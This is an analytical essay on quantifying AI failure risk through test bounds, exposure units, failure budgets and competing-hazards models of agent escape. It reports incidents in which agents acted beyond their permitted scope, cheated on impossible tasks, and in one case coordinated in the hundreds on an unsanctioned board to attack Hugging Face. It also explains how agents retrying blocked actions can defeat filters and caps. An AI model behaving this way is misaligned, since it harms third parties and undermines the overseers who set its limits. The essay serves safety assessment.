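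An assessor with a strong prior needs considerably less testing, but a test of ordinary size still adds almost nothing to their confidence. If they start at 90%, 3,000 trials without a failure raise their confidence to 90.0002%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on similar systems that passed the same kind of verification, using the fraction that turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. Simulations without failures can add to this evidence. Nobody can yet prove that the machine-learning parts of a self-driving car are correct, so they look to simpler safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The counterpart for an AI agent would be a small conventional program that blocks certain actions whatever the model proposes.

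A developer's record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models this is 92%, so the eleventh has an 8% chance of falling short even if it resembles the first ten.

### When experience with an earlier version counts

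*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that a test supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software that the claim is about. A developer who followed this rule would have to restart the count of failure-free tests after every update. The alternative is to include the old version's record in the prior for the new one, which requires an argument that the two versions are alike.

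The version matters because a change that removes one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do, and that some large programs reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to reduce their reliability as to improve it. The surroundings matter because an agent that receives a new tool can fail in ways that were impossible before, and its old record contains no evidence about those failures. The mix of requests matters because the overall failure rate is an average over requests. If all failures come from one kind of request, and that kind grows from one in a million requests to one in a thousand, failures become 1,000 times as common without any change to the model.

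Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so an assessor has to judge the similarity, and any doubt about it lowers the final confidence. Suppose a company is 95% confident that the old version met its limit and 90% confident that the new one is at least as safe in its new setting. Without further knowledge, it can be only 85% confident that the new version meets the limit, since the doubts of 5% and 10% may add up. Zhao and colleagues treat the problem more fully by using a joint prior for the failure rates before and after a change. Their method also covers a vehicle that moves to an easier environment.

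### What a reliability claim must specify

An assessor can judge whether old evidence applies to a claim only by knowing what the claim covers. Pan and colleagues require a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The operating conditions include the intended users, the inputs, the tools and any attacks the system should withstand. For the letter-sorting system described earlier, a complete claim might read: "Version 3, sorting scanned English letters with no memory between them, sends fewer than one letter in 1,000 to the wrong department, based on a random sample of 3,000 letters, all of which staff checked and found correctly sorted." This claim would not cover a new scanner or letters in French.

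The definition of failure has to cover both the result and how the system reaches it. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsound reasoning as failures even when the final answer is right. But a system that detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person has behaved reliably. Two testers who disagree on these points could report different failure rates from the same records.

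Records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad invent an example of a car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

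### Faster and more targeted tests

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a model at once. With 10,000 copies, 300 million one-minute trials would take three weeks. The same number of eight-hour agent tasks would take 27 years. Butler and Finelli accepted that faster testing can work for systems that act rarely. If each test input took a tenth of a second, testing a system that receives one input a day against their aircraft target would take 1.3 years. They also warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Over 300 million trials, the automated judge imagined earlier, which wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, would produce 30,000 false alarms for people to examine.

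Testers can avoid far more trials by concentrating on dangerous situations. For example, an agent might be able to cause a certain harm only when it handles a password, which it does in one use in 10,000. If 30,000 trials with passwords produce no failures, the bound on the failure rate in those situations is one in 10,000. Across all uses, the bound is one in 100 million, the same as after 300 million ordinary trials without a failure.

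The saving depends on the testers knowing which situations are dangerous and how common they are. If passwords actually come up in one use in 1,000, the true bound is ten times as high. If the agent can also cause the harm in one out of every ten million other uses, those failures alone exceed the limit tenfold, and the targeted test would never find them. More generally, Littlewood and Strigini argue that an engineer can load a bridge beyond its normal weight and infer that it will hold under less, but software has no comparable scale of stress. They therefore regard stress tests as better for finding a program's faults than for estimating its reliability.

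According to Pan and colleagues, researchers have tried these methods on current systems, but mostly in laboratories. One group attacked an image classifier with increasing amounts of noise, and another injected errors into a simulated car's perception system. A third disrupted the connections of AI agents and found that reliability depended on both the model and the software around it. These experiments show how systems fail, but the researchers chose the faults. Pan and colleagues say the results need confirmation from real use before anyone can estimate failure rates from them.

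### Evidence from near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so a developer can collect them faster, but counting them doesn't tighten the bound on the harm rate if the developer still has to learn how often they lead to harm. Suppose an agent nearly causes a harm once in 10,000 uses, for instance by drafting a dangerous command that it then withdraws. After three million uses, the developer has recorded about 300 near misses and no harm. By the rule of three, at most 1% of near misses lead to harm, so the harm rate is at most about one in a million. Applying the rule directly to the three million uses without harm gives the same bound.

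Near misses become useful when the developer can learn with less testing how often they lead to harm. It could restart the agent 100 times from each of the 300 near misses. If none of the 30,000 continuations caused harm, the bound would fall to about one in 100 million. This assumes that the continuations are independent, that the restarted situations match real ones and that every harm begins with a near miss of this kind. The straight-line forecasts described earlier replace the restarts with an assumption about the shape of the tail of the risk.

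Self-driving cars provide the main field evidence. Companies testing them in California have to report disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, while Waymo and Zoox showed no clear trend. Pan and colleagues caution that a disengagement is not a crash, and that the count misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims based on extrapolating the trend in disengagements, but consider such forecasts useful for planning tests. The rate could also fall because the people supervising the cars have learned to trust them and intervene less.

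### Structured safety arguments

If no single test is large enough, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Pan and colleagues advise writing one before giving an AI system more autonomy. Their example for the Californian cars has entries for the intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measurements, monitoring and limits. They say the same format would suit AI agents once developers log failures together with the amount of use, but no public collection of such records exists.

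The argument depends on assumptions that could be false. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the chance that each assumption holds and, to be cautious, treating the system as certain to fail if any of them is false. Suppose a safety case shows a lifetime risk of 0.1% if its assumptions hold, but there is a 5% chance that one of them is false. The developer can then claim only that the risk is at most about 5.1%. Further testing that relies on the same assumption could reduce the 0.1% but not the 5%.

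Mathematical proof does not remove this difficulty. A proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the real system may differ from that description. Combining a good development record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expect the improvement to be modest. The guidance for airliner software that they quote set no numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters did not trust the available methods to show that a program met one. It relied on good engineering practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

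### Limiting the harm from one failure

A developer can also design the system so that no single part needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower risk must have separate protection. If the software and a second barrier each fail once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. Showing each rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

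However, independence is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli also imagine three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and vote on every action. If they failed independently, the majority would be wrong about three times in 100 million hours. If the majority were actually wrong once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as often, a year of testing would still have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure. The problem also affects AI systems that check each other, since Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model often fail together.

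The other option is to limit the damage each failure can do. Suppose an agent can spend at most £50 per task, and a test of 3,000 tasks has found no wrongful payments. At the upper bound of one in a thousand, it would make about 1,000 wrongful payments in a million tasks and lose at most about £50,000. A company might accept that loss, and 3,000 trials would then be enough. Without the cap, a single wrongful payment could exceed that total.

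The cap has to hold even when the model tries to bypass it. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every external action with separate software that the agent cannot change, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions until such controls have worked reliably in real use. Researchers have tested these controls on simulated tasks, but nobody has measured how much they reduce failures in real deployments. Some harms have no equivalent of a £50 limit. An agent that needs medical records to do its work can disclose one in a single message, so a developer who cannot block that message has to show that the agent will almost never send it.

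## How to count exposure: measures from medicine, nuclear safety and aviation

A developer who claims that an agent almost never discloses a medical record has to choose a unit of use. Suppose 1,000 people each start 20 runs a month, and the agent makes 50 attempts in a typical run. If it leaks a record ten times in a month, that is one leak per 100,000 attempts, per 2,000 runs or per 100 user-months. If the runs then grow to 100 attempts each and the leaks double to 20, the rate per attempt stays the same, but the rates per run and per user-month double. A forecast based on the number of runs would have been ten leaks.

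Older industries have faced the same choice, and their measures suit some AI harms better than others.

### Person-years and cumulative incidence

Medical researchers often count exposure in person-years. They add up the time for which they observed each person and divide the number of events by the total:

incidence rate = events / person-years

Medical researchers often count events per person-year of observation, which lets them include people who joined a study late or left early. They also report cumulative incidence, the share of a group that has had the event by a stated time, which is the medical counterpart of lifetime risk.

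Two groups can have the same risk but different rates. In an example from *Common mistakes in biostatistics*, one of six smokers dies after six months and one of six non-smokers dies after twelve. One other person in each group drops out halfway through the year. The one-year risk is one in six for both groups. But because the smoker dies earlier, the smokers contribute 5 person-years and the non-smokers 5.5, so the rates are 0.20 and 0.18 deaths per person-year.

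*Average Hazard as Harmonic Mean* shows that an incidence rate is an average of the hazard over time, weighted by the person-time observed in each period. A thousand people followed for one year and a hundred followed for ten both provide 1,000 person-years, but only the second group provides any evidence about the tenth year. The gap between total exposure and length of follow-up can be even greater with AI. A developer can run 10,000 copies of an agent for an hour each and report 10,000 agent-hours, with no evidence about what happens after the first hour.

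The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the user-month. It is a rougher unit than a month of taking a daily tablet, because one user may ask for a recipe while another runs agents day and night.

AI products also change while new users keep joining. *Estimating a population cumulative incidence under calendar time trends* addresses this problem in medicine, where patients enter a study at different dates and the hazard changes over the years. Researchers then cannot estimate cumulative incidence for the whole population beyond the follow-up that every group has completed, unless they add an assumption, such as a constant ratio between the hazards of early and late entrants. If a company's newest users joined a month ago, under a new model, its records support only a one-month figure for them, however many years of data it has on everyone else.

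### The dispute over when Vioxx became dangerous

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how much an average rate can leave out. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports on the APPROVe trial, which tested whether three years of the drug would prevent growths in the bowel. The trial gave rofecoxib to 1,287 patients and a placebo to 1,299. External committees confirmed 46 thrombotic events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, in 3,059 patient-years on the drug (1.50 per 100 patient-years), compared with 26 in 3,327 patient-years on placebo (0.78 per 100). Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, and the trial ended that month, about two months early.

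These rates do not show when the extra 0.72 events per 100 patient-years occurred. Among 10,000 people who took the drug for 18 months, there would have been about 108 extra events if the excess was constant, but none if it all came after the 18th month.

Bresalier and colleagues reported the second pattern, with similar event rates for the first 18 months. They supported this with a test of whether the ratio between the two hazards stayed constant, which gave a p-value of 0.01. In June 2006, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction, quoted in *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006). The researchers had planned to run the test on the logarithm of time but had used time itself. With the logarithm, the p-value was 0.07, which is not significant at the usual level. The journal removed the statements that the risk had increased after 18 months.

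The choice of scale matters because a logarithmic scale stretches the early months, making the step from month 1 to month 6 as large as the step from month 6 to month 36. There were also few events, and the researchers had chosen the 18-month dividing line after looking at the curves.

The correction removed the evidence for a safe period, but it did not show that the danger began at once. HealthDay went further than the correction, reporting that events had diverged before 18 months. The journal's statistical consultant concluded only that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe, according to Physician's First Watch (2006), and Merck still maintained that the risk rose after 18 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Journal Runs Correction on Vioxx* (2006) described a letter in which Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic put the increase at just four months.

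Later evidence suggests that rofecoxib raised the risk soon after patients started taking it. In the final analysis of the trial, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the hazard of a heart attack, stroke or death from certain causes was 1.79 times as high with the drug, and this ratio did not change substantially over time. *Cardiovascular Risk with Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a review of observational studies, found a raised risk within 30 days of starting rofecoxib in five of the seven studies that reported on new users. In the pooled trials that *Tips from Other Journals* summarises, the relative risk of a heart attack did not depend significantly on the length of the trial.

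A risk can also seem to appear late because the evidence takes time to build up. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* looked back at UK patient records. After the drug had been on the market for two years, the estimated ratio for heart attacks and similar events was 1.48, but the confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 2.32, a range that includes no effect. The association became statistically significant only after three years, when the estimate was almost the same, at 1.46. Similarly, a developer who first sees a significant rise in failures in month nine of a deployment could wrongly conclude that the system changed that month.

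A single ratio comparing the hazards of two versions of a product is just as fragile. If that ratio changes over time, the overall figure depends partly on how long the researchers followed each subject, as *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* explains. "Twice as many failures as the old version" may therefore be true over three months but not over a year. AI developers can avoid much of the kind of dispute that arose over Vioxx by reporting failures separately for each month since a user started. They should also decide whether to measure time in days, messages or runs before looking at the data.

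### Reactor-years and chains of events

Nuclear engineers cannot wait for enough accidents to count them. They calculate a core damage frequency, the expected number of times per year of operation that a reactor's fuel will suffer serious damage. The method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the sequences of events that could end in damage and work out the frequency of each:

frequency of a sequence = starting events per year × chance that each safeguard in turn fails

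They then add up the sequences. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) notes that the approach became prominent during the Apollo space programme and lets engineers strengthen a plant at its critical points.

Suppose an agent drafts a message containing private records once in 1,000 runs. A filter misses one such message in 100, and one missed message in ten goes to somebody outside the company. The result is one leak per million runs, which testers can calculate by measuring each of the three higher rates.

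Unlike a burst pipe, an agent can try again after it is blocked, and the calculation is wrong if it does. If the agent rewords a blocked message up to ten times, and each version has a one-in-100 chance of getting past the filter, the chance that one succeeds is 9.6%, so the leak rate is almost ten times the calculated one.

Wisakanto and colleagues raise this difficulty in general terms. Analysts cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid, and an AI system can develop ways of failing that nobody listed. They compare it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record the assumptions behind each estimate. Bands are a fair way to express uncertainty, but they leave a wide range of possible risk. If the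 chance of failure per run is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, the risk over 100 runs could be from 1% to almost 10%.

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so a fleet of 400 reactors accumulates 400 reactor-years every year. At one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, that fleet would average one event every 25 years. Building another 400 reactors would take decades, whereas an AI company can double the number of copies of a model in an afternoon if it has enough computers.

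### Flight hours

Aviation engineers state targets for dangerous failures per flight hour, such as the one-in-a-billion figure discussed earlier under testing. Hours are a natural unit for parts that can fail at any moment, such as engines, but are less suitable for dangers that come with each take-off or landing. If every flight carries a one-in-ten-million risk of a landing accident, the hourly rate is ten times as high for one-hour flights as for ten-hour flights, although passengers face the same landing risk on both.

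Counting an agent's working hours has this weakness too, and the amount of work an agent does in an hour also depends on the computer's speed. If faster chips let an agent finish twelve tasks an hour instead of six, its failures per hour double even though it is no more likely to fail at any task. Hours are a suitable measure for harms that depend on elapsed time, such as an attacker finding an agent's password while the agent is connected to the internet.

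### Adding up small doses

Radiation specialists add up a person's doses over time to get a cumulative dose, and add up the doses of everyone in a group to get a collective dose. If 1,000 people each receive one millisievert, their collective dose is one person-sievert. Planners can use the collective dose to compare two ways of carrying out a repair in a power plant.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice underlies most national radiation rules, warned in its 2007 recommendations against adding up trivial doses across large populations to predict deaths. If ten million people each receive ten microsieverts, less than most people get from natural sources in two days, the collective dose is 100 person-sieverts. At a fatal cancer risk of 5% per sievert, the calculation gives five deaths. But estimates of the risk per sievert come from people who received far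 higher doses, and nobody has measured the effect of ten microsieverts.

For AI, the warning applies when someone measures harm in heavy users and scales it down to light users. Suppose two in 1,000 people who talk to a chatbot for five hours a day become dependent on it. Scaling in proportion to time gives a risk of two in 100,000 for people who use it for three minutes a day, and predicts 2,000 cases among 100 million of them. The real number could be zero if three minutes a day is harmless, and studying heavy users can't establish whether it is. The warning doesn't apply when the risk of each use has been measured directly. If a developer has measured a one-in-a-million chance of a privacy breach per query, 100 million queries will produce about 100 breaches.

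The number of messages one user exchanges with an assistant is comparable to a cumulative dose. How those messages are divided among conversations also matters. In the simulated conversations described earlier, models gave worse answers as a conversation went on, so fifty messages in one conversation are a different exposure from fifty separate questions.

### Failure budgets

Teams that run online services turn a failure rate into a downtime budget. If a team promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, its budget is the remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Unlike the other measures, the budget is tied to a decision. Once the team has used up the budget, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability.

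The single-author preprint *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes failure budgets for AI systems, measured in weighted failures per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

| Kind of use | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Critical decisions, such as credit or medical triage | 1 |
| Customer service | 5 |
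| Internal tools | 20 |
| Experiments | 100 |

In Bajaj's example, a credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month, with one critical failure and one high-severity failure. The paper reports that the assistant has used 50% of its budget and gives it a warning. By Bajaj's formula, the assistant has used only 5%, because five weighted failures in 100,000 requests are 0.05 per 1,000. The paper should therefore have rated it healthy.

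With the figure corrected, the assistant could make 33 critical errors a month about people's credit without exceeding the budget. The allowance also grows with the number of requests, so a company that doubles its traffic is allowed to cause twice as much harm. And the budget resets each month, which makes sense for downtime but not for leaked records, since records leaked last month are still exposed.

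A budget also counts only the failures that somebody notices, so a team with poor monitoring could stay within its budget by missing most of its failures. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that they were discovered only through audits, complaints or manual review. This sample is skewed because failures that nobody discovers never become public.

### When each attempt can end in several ways

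None of these measures was designed for a system that retries after meeting an obstacle. Mohamed Aly Bouke addresses that case in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, a single-author preprint dated 1 October 2026. At each attempt, an agent may complete the task as approved, stop safely, or produce an effect outside its permitted scope, which Bouke calls an escape. If none of these happens, the agent tries again, up to a retry budget of K attempts. The run also continues if the environment blocks an attempt to exceed the permitted scope, as long as retries remain.

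Let s, g and e be the chances of completion, safe stopping and escape at an attempt that the agent reaches, and let h = s + g + e. (If a monitor can end the run, its chance of doing so is added to h.) The agent escapes at attempt t only if nothing ended the run earlier, so the chance of an escape within the budget is

F(K) = sum over t = 1 to K of eₜ × (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ₋₁)

This is the cumulative incidence that medical researchers use when a patient can die of several causes. If the chances are the same at every attempt, it simplifies to

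F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended in some way by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes. As K grows, the chance of escape approaches e/h.

Setting F(K) equal to a tolerance ε and solving for K gives the largest acceptable budget:

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If ε is at least e/h, no budget exceeds the tolerance.

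In Bouke's example, an agent has ten attempts, never stops safely, and is as likely to escape as to complete the task on each attempt. If both chances are 0.01, F is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^10) = 0.0915, which the preprint gives as 0.092. If both are 0.10, F is 0.5 × (1 − 0.80^10) = 0.446. The ratio of completions to escapes is one to one in both cases, so that ratio alone is a poor guide to the risk of escape in a run of fixed length. The lifetime-risk formula introduced at the start gives 65% for the second agent because it ignores that a run can end in success before an escape happens.

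The table adds two invented agents and a tolerance of 5%.

| Agent | s | g | e | Escape within 10 attempts | Escape with no limit | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to finish | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 9.1% | 50% | 5 |
| Quick to finish | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 44.6% | 50% | None |
| Often stops safely | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.5% | 10% | 6 |
| Never stops, impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 9.6% | 100% | 5 |

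A test with ten attempts would barely distinguish the agent that often stops from the one that never does. The first would escape in 6.5% of runs and the second in 9.6%, and testers would need about 1,200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With no limit on attempts, the first escapes in one run in ten and the second always escapes. A developer who plans to lengthen runs therefore needs to know how often the agent stops, which can't be worked out from a count of failures alone.

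Bouke also splits the chance of escape into two factors, e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its scope and b is the chance that the environment allows the attempt to take effect. In one experiment that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. If a test environment blocks everything, b is zero and the test records no escapes, however often the agent tries. The same agent could escape regularly in a workplace with looser permissions. A tester who logs blocked attempts would see this risk in advance.

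The maximum budget is valid only if the chances stay constant. An agent that knows it has two attempts left may behave differently from one that has fifty, and Bouke warns that estimates made under one budget may not carry over to another. The model also stops at the first escape, so it doesn't distinguish a trivial overstep from a disaster or include anything the agent does afterward.

### What incident reports and evaluations leave out

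Bouke used the model to audit 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents, published between January 2025 and September 2026. Only one of the incidents happened in an ordinary deployment, and the rest happened during training, internal tests or evaluations. In six incidents, the agent could not complete its task within its permitted scope, and in nine others the report did not make clear whether the task was possible. In thirteen incidents, the agent carried on instead of stopping. One early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did try to stop, but its abort command did not work because of a configuration error, and it tried to give up seven more times. A record of outcomes alone would not show that it had tried to stop.

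| What the evaluation recorded | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An effect outside the scope, or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Running out of attempts counted together with failure | 79 |

The evaluations used 17 units for an attempt, ranging from a tool call to a minute of elapsed time. Ninety of them did not state whether the agent knew its budget, and none recorded everything needed to apply the model.

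That finding follows partly from the method, since Bouke chose the questions to fit the model. Some answers were also hard to code. When a second reader judged the incidents independently, the two readers agreed on whether the task was possible in only 55% of cases. For about half of the evaluations, only one person coded the answers. Still, the conclusion that no evaluation was complete held even when Bouke resolved every unclear answer in the evaluations' favour.

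### Many copies at once

If N agents each have a chance F of escaping and are independent, the lifetime-risk formula gives the chance that at least one escapes:

1 − (1 − F)^N

If 1,200 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of escaping, independently of one another, the chance that at least one escapes is 70%. Bouke notes that without independence, the chance can be anywhere from F to N × F, capped at 100%, which for these agents means from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if all 1,200 would escape together, as with the shared flaw described at the start.

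In July 2026, OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of them attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these took part in the attack.

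How the agents came to take part is stronger evidence that they influenced one another than how many did. If 1,200 agents had each acted independently, with a 58% chance of taking part, there would also have been about 700 participants. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the board had joined the attack.

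The agents also had a common reason to cheat. Those that began looking for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task, which OpenAI had given them unintentionally. According to OpenAI's figures, the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Cutting off communication would therefore have removed only one source of correlation, because isolated agents with the same weights and the same impossible task could still fail together.

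Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their counts are approximate, but the assumption of independence would still fail if they were off by a hundred agents in either direction.

Sharing also weakens a limit on each agent's attempts, because the group can continue past that limit if one agent picks up where another stopped. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board passed its accumulated work to a successor as its own computing budget ran low. The simplest assumption is that N agents with K attempts each behave like one agent with N × K attempts, but Bouke treats this as a hypothesis to test, since shared findings could also change the chance of success at each attempt.

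Nuclear engineers roughly correct for shared causes with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that affect all its duplicates at once. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands, but with a beta factor of 5%, they would do so about 51 times in a million. For copies of one AI model with the same instructions, the beta factor could be far higher than 5%. The correction assumes that duplicates fail at the same moment from the same cause, so it does not describe a plan that spreads from agent to agent over several days.

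A developer can count the attack on Hugging Face as one incident or as 700 failures, one for each agent that took part. The average number of failures per agent launched would be a poor forecast for the next evaluation. If 30,000 independent agents each had a 2.3% chance of joining an attack, nearly every evaluation would have between 650 and 750 participants. But if participation spreads through messages, most evaluations could have none and a few could have hundreds. To forecast this kind of harm, a developer needs the number of incidents per month and the size of each.

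### Matching the unit to the harm

A unit of exposure suits a harm if doubling the number of units, with everything else the same, roughly doubles the number of failures. No single unit meets this test for every harm.

| Harm | Suitable unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous answer to a single question | Query | Risk varies greatly between queries, and users can resend one that nearly worked |
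| An agent exceeding its authority after meeting an obstacle | Attempt | Testers define an attempt in different ways |
| Damage during a task that starts with an empty memory | Run, grouped by kind and length of task | The rate changes if tasks get longer |
| Leaks from memory, or advice that gets worse over time | User-month, grouped by time since the user started | Some users are far more active than others |
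| A fault or plan that many copies share | Incident per month, with its size | There are few incidents to learn from |

Queries are the easiest unit to count, and they are the right unit for a model that answers unrelated questions. They are a poor measure for an agent that acts on its own, because one request can lead to a few actions or thousands. Attempts are a better unit for agents, but only if the developer also records how each run ended. User-months are a rough measure, but they are the best choice for assistants with persistent memory because they are the only unit in the table that can show whether an assistant becomes riskier for the same person.

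A developer doesn't have to choose one unit in advance. If each log entry contains the date, user, run and attempt number, an analyst can calculate all of these rates later and see which stays steadiest as use changes. The analyst can't do this with an evaluation that publishes only a single failure rate.

### How severity enters

Apart from Bajaj's budgets, these measures count events regardless of severity. The simplest correction is to multiply each failure by its cost. Suppose one system loses £10 in one use out of 100, and another loses £100,000 in one use out of a million. Both lose an average of 10 pence per use, so the correction treats them as equal, although a small company might survive a £10 loss but not a £100,000 one.

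Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, suggests using conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, for AI in hospitals. This measure is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. In a simulated year of use, it rose from 0.08 to 0.28 while the model's ability to rank patients by risk stayed stable. A monitor tracking the measure would have raised an alarm by the sixth month. The simulation illustrates the idea but is not evidence about any real hospital.

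The 5% level would not distinguish the two systems above. Both fail in fewer than 5% of uses, so the worst 5% includes every failure, and the average loss there is £2 for both. In the worst 0.01% of uses, the averages are £10 and £1,000. The percentage chosen must be no larger than the probability of the disaster, and a developer usually has no data on events that rare, for the same reasons that limit tests without failures.

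For harms that are individually small, Chakraborty proposes cumulative regret, the total difference between the results of the decisions made and the results the best decisions would have produced, judged in hindsight. For example, a system might repeatedly recommend watching a slow-growing cancer instead of treating it. Each recommendation may look reasonable, but the delays add up. Calculating regret requires knowing what the best decision would have been, and this may remain a guess for a patient who was never treated.

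Weights like Bajaj's make severity easy to report, but they also let a reduction in minor errors offset a critical one. At 3 points for a critical failure and 0.5 for a minor one, preventing six minor errors makes up for one critical error. That may be tolerable for a shopping assistant. For a medical assistant, a developer can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. It could allow a certain number of minor errors per 1,000 queries and cap the lifetime risk of irreversible harm across all copies of the model. That cap would not grow with traffic or reset each month.
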